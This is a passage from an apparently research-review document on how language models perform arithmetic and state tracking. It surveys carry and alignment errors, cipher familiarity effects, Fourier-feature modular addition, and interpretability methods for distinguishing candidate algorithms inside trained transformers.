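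Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, one number shifts left or right by up to ten places before the addition. For example, an answer to 555,555 + 123,456 that begins 567900 matches the start of 5,555,550 + 123,456, where the first number has shifted one place left. An error counted as misalignment only if the first six digits matched, which would happen with a random answer about 0.002 percent of the time.

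In a close carry error, the leftmost wrong digit is off by one, and the column to its right adds up to 9 or 10, counting any carry into it. The model either wrongly carries when the sum is 9 or fails to carry when it is 10. If models replaced a random digit with another random digit, only about 2 percent of their errors would be close carry errors.

Close carries and misalignments together accounted for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly misalignments. An accuracy score would not show this difference, which matters to anyone trying to fix the errors.

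The misalignments depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any remainder at the end, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. It was more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also appear to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places, or one token. The Gemini and Gemma models use one token per digit and most often shifted a number by one place, which is also one token.

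The school method doesn't make 51-digit sums easier than 50-digit ones, so this regularity must come from how the network reads numbers. Bie and colleagues also cite earlier work that improved GPT-4's accuracy by using separators to force digits to be grouped from the right. But three-digit tokens can't be the whole cause of misalignment, since the models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often.

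A similar slip appears in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) had it multiply every pair of whole numbers, in order of size, until it made a mistake. It made no mistakes up to 126 × 126, then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. The last step of the school method is to add 254 and 10,160, and dropping the carry from the tens column gives 10,314.

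### What follows if each borderline carry can fail

Suppose a network doing addition makes mistakes only on borderline carries, and gets each one wrong independently with probability p. The probability that it gets a sum right is then (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of borderline carries in the sum.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10, so 19 columns in 100 are borderline. If a carry comes in, the borderline pairs are those that add up to 8 or 9, and there are again 19. A 50-digit sum therefore has about 9.5 borderline columns on average. If the network fails on 1 percent of borderline carries, it gets about 91 percent of 50-digit sums right (0.99^9.5) and about 83 percent of 100-digit sums. To reach 99 percent at 50 digits, it would have to fail on only about one borderline carry in a thousand.

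Bie and colleagues tested the independence assumption on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, counting how many each model got right before its first mistake. If failures are independent and each has probability p, the chance of exactly i successes before the first failure is p(1 − p)ⁱ. They set p to match each model's error rate. First mistakes would come late if a network broke down only after a certain length, and early if it sometimes ignored carrying altogether. The counts were mostly close to the formula, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last borderline carry.

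Because the count stops at the first mistake, it can't show whether one mistake makes another more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that mistakes can make later ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then had them keep a running total as each word arrived. If a model got each step right 99 percent of the time, independently, half of its runs would be error-free after 69 steps. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, yet fewer than half of its runs were error-free after 15. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models still showed this effect, but it disappeared when models reasoned in writing before each answer.

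Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that a formula with independent errors fits whole answers poorly. They propose that small errors in the attention mechanism add up over the length of the text, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, accuracy at length c is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where r measures the noise. Suppose this formula and the independent one both give 91 percent at 50 digits:

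| Length of the numbers | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 digits | 95% | above 99.9% |
| 50 digits | 91% | 91% |
| 100 digits | 83% | 45% |

A near-perfect record on short sums would therefore be much less reassuring if errors accumulate.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fit well almost everywhere but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. They suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths. To check, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits and follow fixed steps. With this prompt, the model's accuracy matched the formula's predictions. The new prompt also made the model write out its intermediate results,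 so the two prompts differ in more than the method. Still, an erratic accuracy curve is a reason to doubt that one procedure handles every length.

If their explanation is right and the model loses track of each digit's position, labeling the positions should help. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, in which the power of x next to each digit marks its position. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

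In all of these models, chance describes how errors are spread over different sums. A network with fixed weights can still repeat the same mistake on the same sum indefinitely. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part and a random part. A tester can do something similar by asking the same question twenty times. Taking the most common answer may help if the wrong answers vary, but it won't if the same wrong answer keeps coming back.

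### Different procedures that make the same carry errors

Shifted numbers and missed carries are the mistakes of someone who knows the school method but applies it carelessly. The method works for numbers of any length if every step is done correctly. A network can therefore run a general algorithm and still be unreliable, and a set of heuristics that covers its domain well could be more accurate within that domain.

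But these errors don't prove that the network is doing long addition. Language models write an answer from left to right, while the school method works from right to left, so a model has to decide whether to carry into a column before it has written the digits to the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models use a heuristic that looks only one column ahead. The heuristic misses a carry that starts further to the right, and the resulting error looks like a failed carry in long addition.

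Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose another mechanism, based on Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. On their account, the network estimates the combined value of all the columns to the right and rounds down to get the carry. If the next two columns add up to 9 and 8, the true value is 9/10 + 8/100 = 0.98, so there should be no carry. But a little noise can push the estimate above 1 and produce a false carry. In their best fit, the noise is typically about 0.05, and the resulting curve accounts for 80 percent of the variation in the observed error rates.

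All three accounts predict errors near borderline carries, and all three could roughly pass the independence test, because random digits scatter the difficult columns at random. Telling them apart requires looking further to the right. The table gives each method's chance of getting a digit wrong, depending on what the next two columns add up to before any carries. It assumes that all later columns are zero, that long addition fails on 1 percent of borderline carries, and that the lookahead rule treats a 9 as no carry.

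| Next two columns add up to | Correct carry | Long addition with slips | Noisy estimate | One-column lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, then 0 | 0 | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| 9, then 8 | 0 | 1% | 34% | 0% |
| 9, then 15 | 1 | 1% | 16% | 100% |
| 10, then 5 | 1 | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Testing a few hundred sums of each type would distinguish these methods. Bie and colleagues grouped columns only by their final total, which combines the first two rows and the last two rows. Their results are still evidence against this form of the lookahead rule, because the rule never adds a carry that shouldn't be there, and the models often did. The rule would get only about 9 percent of random 50-digit sums right, so a model that scores well above that must be using more than this rule.

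Evidence from the networks' activations supports the view that the carry is the weak point. Wen and colleagues used probes to read the column sum and the carry from Qwen3-4B's activations, then combined them into a digit, which was right 86.7 percent of the time. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0 percent, while substituting the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 percent. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied three-digit sums in a small Gemma model. The model got about half of the sums wrong, but their probes recovered the correct first digit more than 90 percent of the time. They think the activations probably hold a partial, noisy version of the answer that the probes learn to clean up.

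Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B internally uses many narrow rules for short sums instead of a column-by-column procedure. Bie and colleagues conclude from their own results that current models rely on error-prone strategies for addition, which is a safer claim than that the models run the school method badly.

One pattern of errors in multiplication is harder to explain as a slip in the school method. *Close enough?* (2026) examines 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column of products computed by a small Qwen3.5 model. In 92.7 percent of cases, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one (both even or both odd), compared with 44.4 percent expected by chance. A carry that is off by one would instead change the digit's parity. The model seems to get the parity right but the size wrong, as we would expect if separate rules determined each.

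### Errors that follow what is common in text

To test whether a model prefers familiar answers, a researcher needs a task in which the steps stay the same while the answer becomes more or less common. Long random sums are unsuitable because most have never appeared in any text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A general decoding procedure would work equally well on any message. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 percent of messages that were likely sentences and 13 percent of those that were unlikely word sequences.

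On shift ciphers, GPT-4 got 82 percent right with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and only 2 percent with a shift of 2. Moving letters two places is no harder than moving them three, but Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and writers often use the same shift when they explain ciphers.

Given a cipher with a shift of 12, GPT-4 incorrectly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." If it had only miscounted a few letters, the output would have contained misspelled words. Instead, GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence with a different meaning, which suggests that it was guessing at likely text.

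McCoy and colleagues also checked that the rare version of a task wasn't simply harder. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80 percent accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32 percent. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. For numbers, where the two directions come up about equally often, GPT-4 scored 82 percent in ascending order and 80 percent in descending, so sorting backward isn't difficult in itself.

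A preference for likely text is a heuristic, but a model can have this preference and also follow a procedure. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, separated the two by asking GPT-4 to decode single words one letter at a time, using all 25 shifts. They worked out in advance what each method would look like:

- An exact procedure would be right at every shift.
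- A noisy procedure would get worse as the number of steps grew, then recover after 13, because going back 25 places is the same as going forward one.
- Memorization would help most at 13, the shift that online forums use to hide spoilers.
- A preference for likely answers would favor real words over nonsense at any shift.

GPT-4's results combined the last three. Accuracy fell and then recovered as the shift grew, with a spike at 13, even though that shift requires the most steps. Accuracy also ranged from 26 to 70 percent depending on how likely the answer was. In a statistical model that included all of these factors, each had a clear effect.

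The written steps show how the preference works. A model might correctly decode the letters S, T, A and Z, then give "STAY" as its final answer. The same habit can also correct a mistake. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 made errors in its steps but still gave the right answer in 34 of 100 cases when the answer was a common word, and in only 1 of 100 when it was a nonsense string. A tester who saw only the final answers would count those 34 as evidence that the procedure worked.

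GPT-4 was nearly perfect at the equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. It could therefore do the calculation the cipher requires, so its failures on letters don't show that it lacked a general procedure.

Training a model to reason weakens these effects without removing them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. It did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, except when the researchers made the tasks harder. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for first letters, but used far more reasoning tokens. The length of a model's reasoning can thus show that a task is harder for it even when its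 accuracy is nearly the same.

Larger models also seem to depend less on how familiar the numbers are. Sato measured the correlation between Qwen2.5 models' accuracy on multiplication and how often the numbers appear in web text. It fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest, which Sato interprets as a shift from memorization to algorithms. But part of this fall is a statistical artifact. The largest model got 98.6 percent of products up to 99 × 99 right, and with so few errors the correlation could hardly exceed 0.20. It could reach 0.86 for the smallest model, which got 55 percent right.

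A tester can also find a model's default answers directly by asking a question with no right answer. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, yet each model clearly favored some over others. If a model's mistakes on real ciphers cluster on the shifts it favored here, this suggests that it falls back on a default when the calculation fails.

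### The same sums done in code

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. It usually wrote a short Python program to do the addition, which Python does exactly for whole numbers of any practical length. It was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100 percent as the numbers grew. Because the model and the questions were the same as before, the improvement shows that most of the earlier errors came from the arithmetic, not from misunderstanding the request.

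The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Sato points out that a model may skip the tool when the numbers look easy, or to save time on a long problem. If it skips the tool on 2 percent of sums and gets 40 percent of those wrong, it will get 0.8 percent of all sums wrong even if it copies every result correctly. Testing the tool alone wouldn't reveal these errors, so a tester also has to record how often the model uses it and compare the tool's output with the final answer.

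## Matching internal traces to candidate algorithms

Several explanations can fit the same pattern of errors, as they do for missed carries. They differ more in what they predict inside the network, because each method needs particular quantities at particular places. Before looking inside, a researcher can list the algorithms the network might be running and work out each one's signature, meaning what probes, patching and errors should show if the network runs it. The researcher then inspects the network and compares the results with each signature.

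It matters that a candidate algorithm's signature is derived before anyone looks for it in the network. A network holds so many internal numbers that someone who looks without a prediction will nearly always find something resembling a pattern. A signature derived beforehand can fail to match what the network does, which rules out that candidate.

### Numbers as angles on a circle

The clearest recovery of a whole algorithm comes from the transformer mentioned earlier that learned addition modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this one-layer model with 512 neurons on 30 percent of the possible sums. Tom Lieberum noticed that its internal values varied periodically with the inputs, and Neel Nanda worked out from the weights an algorithm that would explain this. Nanda therefore arrived at the candidate algorithm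 after some of the model's internal values had been examined, but it implied many further predictions that could have failed.

The algorithm treats numbers as angles, as a clock face does. On a clock, adding five hours turns the hand by a fixed angle, and a full turn returns it to where it started. For a modulus P, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P and 2π is a full turn. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times the angle goes around the circle as a increases from 0 to P.

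The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which together make up a Fourier feature. Adding the stored values of two numbers doesn't add their angles. But multiplying them in the right combinations does, by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score a candidate answer c, the network combines these results with the cosine and sine of c:

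cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

If c is the right answer, the angle on the left is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is 1. When P is prime, as 113 is, every other c scores less than 1.

### 5 + 4 modulo 7 by hand

The answer is 2, because 9 − 7 = 2. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees (cosine −0.22, sine −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7 degrees (cosine −0.90, sine −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97. The angle with that cosine and sine is 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2.

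These are the scores for every candidate answer at each of the three frequencies:

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

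At any single frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the runner-up. But the right answer scores 1 at every frequency, and the runner-up changes from one frequency to the next, so the right answer's total is 3.5 higher than any other answer's.

Using several frequencies matters much more with 113 numbers on the circle, because a single frequency gives the correct answer a margin of only about 0.0015. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

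### Comparing the network with the formula

If the network runs this algorithm, its representations of the input numbers should contain only a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The identities also predict coefficients. In the formula for cos(w(a + b)), the product of cosines and the product of sines must have weights of equal size and opposite sign. At frequency 14, the researchers measured weights of 44.6 and −43.6. Across the five frequencies, the formula explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variation in the neuron activity that the output weights pick up.

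Ablation then showed that the network depends on these quantities. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the neurons' output, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability. When they instead kept only those frequencies in the final scores, its loss (a measure of how little probability it gives to right answers) fell by 70 percent, so the parts that the algorithm doesn't account for were slightly harmful. The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 neurons with values calculated from formulas of the predicted kind, and accuracy didn't change.

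Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, but the frequencies differed between networks. The identities and the ablation results held in all four. A signature for this algorithm should therefore require a few frequencies combined in the predicted way, but not specific frequencies.

The individual neurons look much less like an algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simpler network that adds modulo 23. Each neuron works at one frequency and raises the score of the right answer, but it also adds errors to the scores that depend on how far its wave is shifted. The shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the errors cancel when the neurons' contributions are summed. One short formula gives every neuron's contribution, so together the neurons still run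 an algorithm.

For an idealized version of this network, He and colleagues prove that two wrong answers still get a boost after the voting, each half as large as the right answer's. These wrong answers are double the first input and double the second. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2, they are 3 (from 5 + 5) and 1 (from 4 + 4). One would expect these mistakes from such a network if it were trained too weakly to separate the scores.

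Other networks show similar traces. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds periodic features and the same identities in a network that generates images, and Llama 3 8B uses Fourier features in ordinary addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach to other mathematical operations, though researchers have since proposed rival explanations of how networks trained on such tasks work.

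### The algorithm forms before the test score moves

Removing the five frequencies harms a network's performance only to the extent that the network uses them. Nanda and colleagues therefore tracked the algorithm's growth by measuring, throughout training, how much the removal hurt performance on the training sums.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized the sums and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing those frequencies hurt its performance more and more, although the loss on both training and unseen sums stayed nearly flat. The network shed its memorized answers only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. The training procedure penalized large weights, and the algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorized answers do. Without that penalty or something like it, the networks never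 switched to the algorithm.

By pass 9,000, most of the algorithm was in place, but the memorized answers had more influence on the network's output. Its accuracy on unseen sums was therefore poor, and someone who tested it then would have concluded that it had only memorized.

This kind of analysis took a lot of manual work even on a very small network, and the measure depends on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Modular addition is also an unusually easy target, because researchers can use its mathematics to work out what to look for.

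### Keeping track of shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, worked with several candidate algorithms from the start. Their models read a sequence of shuffles and, after each one, gave the current order of the objects. The result depends on the order of the shuffles. If we start from ABC and swap the first two objects, then the last two, we get BCA. If we swap the last two first, we get CAB.

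S3 is the set of all 6 shuffles of three objects, and S5 is the set of all 120 shuffles of five. Many other tasks that involve tracking a changing state can be translated into shuffles of five objects, so S5 is a useful stand-in for them.

Shuffles also prevent a model from guessing the answer from only the last few steps. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes models that learned to follow chains of up to 40 relations between entities and then seemed to follow chains of 80. Activation patching showed that they were guessing from the last few relations. The paper then switched to a task based on permutations (the mathematical term for shuffles), where changing any step changes the result.

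A network can still take a partial shortcut by tracking parity, which is whether a shuffle amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. The final order has odd parity if the sequence contains an odd number of odd shuffles. BCA and CAB both take two swaps to reach, so they have the same parity even though the order of the swaps changed the result. The network can therefore find the parity by counting the odd shuffles, without composing anything, and this rules out half of the possible answers.

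### Four candidates and their signatures

Li and colleagues considered four ways in which a transformer might compose a sequence. With eight shuffles, they would work like this:

- A sequential algorithm composes the first two shuffles in one layer, adds the third in the next layer, and so on. It needs about one layer per shuffle.
- A parallel algorithm finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. This is possible for S3, but theorists believe that S5 needs more layers as the sequence grows.
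- An associative algorithm composes neighboring pairs, then joins the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. Eight shuffles take three layers, and 100 take seven. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes how a transformer can compute the parity of a string of bits in the same way.
- A parity-associative algorithm finds the parity of the final order in a few early layers, by counting. It works out the rest by joining pairs, fours and eights.

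To tell these apart, the researchers used activation patching on pairs of sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. At one layer, they replaced the model's internal states at the first few positions of the altered sequence with those from the original, then checked whether this restored the original answer.

The number of positions they have to replace shows how far information about the first shuffle has traveled by that layer. In the associative algorithm, the second position holds the product of shuffles 1 and 2 after one layer. After two layers, the fourth position holds the product of the first four shuffles, and replacing only the first three positions no longer helps. The researchers also trained probes at every layer to read the final order and its parity.

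| Candidate | Positions to restore after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Probe for the final order | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2, 3, 4 | Works for sequences one shuffle longer at each layer | Improves along with the order, or never works |
| Parallel | 1 until the layer that finds the answer, then all 8 | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers |
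| Associative | 2, 4, 8 | Works for sequences twice as long at each layer | Improves along with the order, or never works |
| Parity-associative | 2, 4, 8 if both sequences have the same parity; otherwise these restore everything except parity | Works for sequences twice as long at each layer | Perfect after a few layers |

### One design and data set, two mechanisms

For the main experiments, Li and colleagues started with Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. They generated a million different sequences of 100 shuffles for each of S3 and S5, trained the model on 90 percent and kept the rest for analysis. They also trained larger Pythia models and GPT-2 models, some from scratch.

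The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative signature and the other the parity-associative one. The researchers found no sign of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. Patching and probing always put any given model in the same group. Two training runs could end up in different groups even when they differed only in the order of their training examples.

The parity-associative algorithm deserves closer scrutiny than the others, because the researchers knew of no earlier proposal for it and may well have added it after seeing some results. But it also fits other kinds of measurements. On S3, one attention head in a parity-associative model gave significantly more attention to odd shuffles than to even ones at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most about 3 percent for any head in an associative model. At around the second layer, probes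 of parity-associative models gave the right order a probability of one third, which is what the parity alone would give, since three of the six orders have each parity.

A parity-associative model thus combines a heuristic with a structured procedure. Counting odd shuffles can't determine the order by itself, but it always gives the right parity.

### Where accuracy drops

Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to a certain sequence length, usually close to the length of the training sequences, and then their accuracy fell steeply. In associative models, accuracy on the order and on its parity fell at the same length, while in parity-associative models, accuracy on the order fell first. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

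The number of layers doesn't explain these limits, because seven rounds of pairing cover 128 shuffles and twelve would cover 4,096. One possible explanation is that the models learned largely separate solutions for each sequence length, as experiments on S5 in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggest transformers do. In that case, a model could show the associative signature at every length it was trained on and still have no solution for length 150. By this report's definition, it would run a general algorithm only on a domain with a maximum length.

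Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from scratch and found that only the parity heuristic worked on long sequences. Most of the networks had three or four layers, and four rounds of pairing cover at most 16 shuffles. After a short stretch of exact answers, the networks still got the parity right but did no better than chance at picking among the orders that shared it. On S5, 60 orders share each parity, so chance is 1.67 percent, and the networks gave the right order in 1.65 to 1.66 percent of the cases where they had the parity right. An ordinary accuracy score would make this look like complete failure, though its exact value shows that the networks still track parity.

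Much longer training barely helped. After five million training steps on shuffles of four objects, a transformer was reliable only for the first nine shuffles. Beyond that, it got the parity right more than 99 percent of the time but the exact order right only about one time in twelve, the rate expected from guessing among the 12 orders with the right parity.

### What a matching signature leaves open

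Li and colleagues stress that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient. A network that runs the associative algorithm must show the associative signature, but another mechanism might show it too. The results are therefore more useful for ruling out candidates than for confirming the one that remains.

Patching shows where information goes but gives little evidence of what the network does with it. At each join, an associative model has to compose two shuffles. S3 has only 36 possible pairs, so a lookup table could hold every result. S5 has 14,400, which a model with 160 million weights might also store. The signature would look the same whether the model looked up the result or computed it. The researchers suspect that parity-associative models compute the non-parity part of the answer by a brittle method, perhaps based on heuristics or memorization.

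The evidence for modular addition is stronger in this respect, because the researchers checked the operation itself. They compared the network's coefficients with those in the identities, then replaced neurons with formulas and found that the network still worked.

Another way to strengthen the case is to change the proposed internal state and predict what the network will answer next. Zhang and Li did this with six recurrent networks that, partway through training, could narrow the order down to a group of three possibilities but no further. They found a few directions in the internal state that seemed to record which group it was (three directions in four of the networks, and seven in the other two). They copied only those directions from one sequence into another and let the network continue. Over the next 50 shuffles, 90 to 99.9 percent of its answers fell in the group that the copied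 state implied.

These checks help only if the right algorithm is on the list of candidates. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, reduce the dependence on a handwritten list. They rewrite a trained transformer as a program in RASP, a family of simple programming languages designed to match what transformers can do, then use interventions to search for a small part of the program that is enough by itself. On small transformers that handle longer inputs than they were trained on, this often yields a short, readable program.

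### Steering which mechanism forms

The order of the examples can decide which algorithm a model learns, and deliberate changes to training have a larger effect. When Li and colleagues trained models to predict only the parity before training them on the full task with S3, the models became parity-associative. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which usually become associative.

They could also push models the other way. They first trained new models to predict the next shuffle in generated documents where some shuffles tended to occur together, then taught them the real task. All of these models learned the associative algorithm. Training on documents of completely random shuffles had no such effect. It isn't obvious why learning which shuffles occur together should discourage the parity shortcut.

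Training on short sequences first and gradually lengthening them had no clear effect on which mechanism formed. After training on sequences of up to 25 shuffles, all five models in this experiment were perfect at that length, so their accuracy didn't show which mechanism each one used. The difference appeared when training moved to 50 shuffles, which the associative models could handle but not the parity-associative ones.

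Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found a similar split by keeping the data order fixed and changing the random starting weights. All of their two-layer transformers learned to sort lists of 16 numbers perfectly. Some used attention in both layers, while others sorted just as well after the researchers removed attention from the second. Only the networks that used attention in both layers could also sort much longer lists.

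When both layers' starting weights had a scale of 0.010, 26 percent of the networks came to use both layers. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to 100 percent, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero.

When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that relied on one attention layer did better on long lists, so using more of the network isn't always better. In both tasks, performance on long lists depended on how a network handled numbers that are close together, which are rare in short lists and common in long ones. The one-layer sorters failed on runs of consecutive numbers even at the length they were trained on, but random test lists almost never contained such a run.

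A finding about one trained model therefore may not apply to a retrained copy, even if the design and the data are identical. The copy needs its own inspection, or at least a test on inputs where the possible mechanisms would produce different outputs.

### Language models that look up the answer at the end

The models in these experiments were trained for a single artificial task. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to language models with no special training. These models read a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and then had to say what one of the boxes contained.

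The researchers wrote down what probe results to expect under each hypothesis. If a model updates a record of all the boxes as it reads, a probe at the last word should recover the location of every object. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained largely on computer code, such probes were right less than 30 percent of the time about objects the text had mentioned. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90 percent of the time.

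The model also doesn't seem to work through the changes to that one box layer by layer, as a sequential algorithm would, because the box's earlier contents weren't readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects from the text all at once, only after the question appears. They suspect it can do this because the text names each object, whereas a sequence of shuffles never states the resulting order.

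The model handles removals by marking an object as removed, without effectively linking the mark to a box. This heuristic gives correct answers on the original test, where each object appears in only one box. It should fail if the text says to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3. In tests of this case, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 84 percent of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so 49 percent of the time. Erasing the mark from the internal state at a single layer corrected 66 percent of CodeLlama's failures and 59 percent of Llama's, so the mark was a cause of the mistakes.

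## Addition in Llama 3 and the board in Othello-GPT: two disputed verdicts

Two research groups disagree about how nearly the same language model does small sums. In October 2024, one group concluded that Llama 3 8B does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rather than an algorithm. In May 2026, the other concluded that Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of the same size, has a general addition mechanism that it also uses for dates and times. Both groups used patching and ablation as well as probes, so careless probing doesn't explain the disagreement.

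### The evidence for a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on the four basic arithmetic operations, with numbers up to 300. In the circuit they found, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer there. The circuit's faithfulness of 0.96 shows that they found the right components, but not how those components compute the answer.

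They therefore ranked the neurons in each of these layers by how much patching them changed the answer. The top 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 percent, were enough to keep faithfulness high. They plotted when these neurons were active and listed the patterns in the plots. Some neurons respond when a number or the result falls within a range, some to a remainder (an even first number, for example), and some to particular digits. A few respond when the two numbers are equal.

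A program then compared every neuron with every pattern. If a pattern fitted 5,000 prompts, for example, the program took the 5,000 prompts that activated the neuron most and counted a match if at least 60 percent of them fitted the pattern. By this measure, 91 percent of the neurons matched at least one type of heuristic. The threshold is strict for narrow patterns but loose for broad ones. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on evenness would still score about 50 percent on that pattern.

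The ablation results are stronger evidence. For each type of heuristic, the researchers switched off the matching neurons and tested the model on 100 prompts to which the heuristic applied and 100 to which it didn't. Accuracy on the prompts where it applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and generally fell less on the others.

Overlapping heuristics would produce a partial drop like this, because the remaining ones still support the right answer. But an algorithm could also produce one. In the worked example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, deleting any one of the three frequencies leaves the right answer well ahead, even though the trigonometric method is exact.

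Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The errors therefore seem to come from weaker support for the right answer rather than from missing heuristics.

Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, built up its heuristics gradually. At every stage the researchers examined, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They saw no sign of a sudden switch between mechanisms like the one in the network that learned addition modulo 113.

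### Twenty-eight neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months as points on a circle, so it could instead turn halfway around that circle, much as the modular-addition network turns angles.

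They first looked for where the model combines the two inputs. For each quantity, such as the starting month, they trained a search for a few directions in the internal state that, when patched, would change the answer as expected. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month and the number of months separately. Just after it, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, but swapping the answer worked. Separate searches for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums all identified the same layer.

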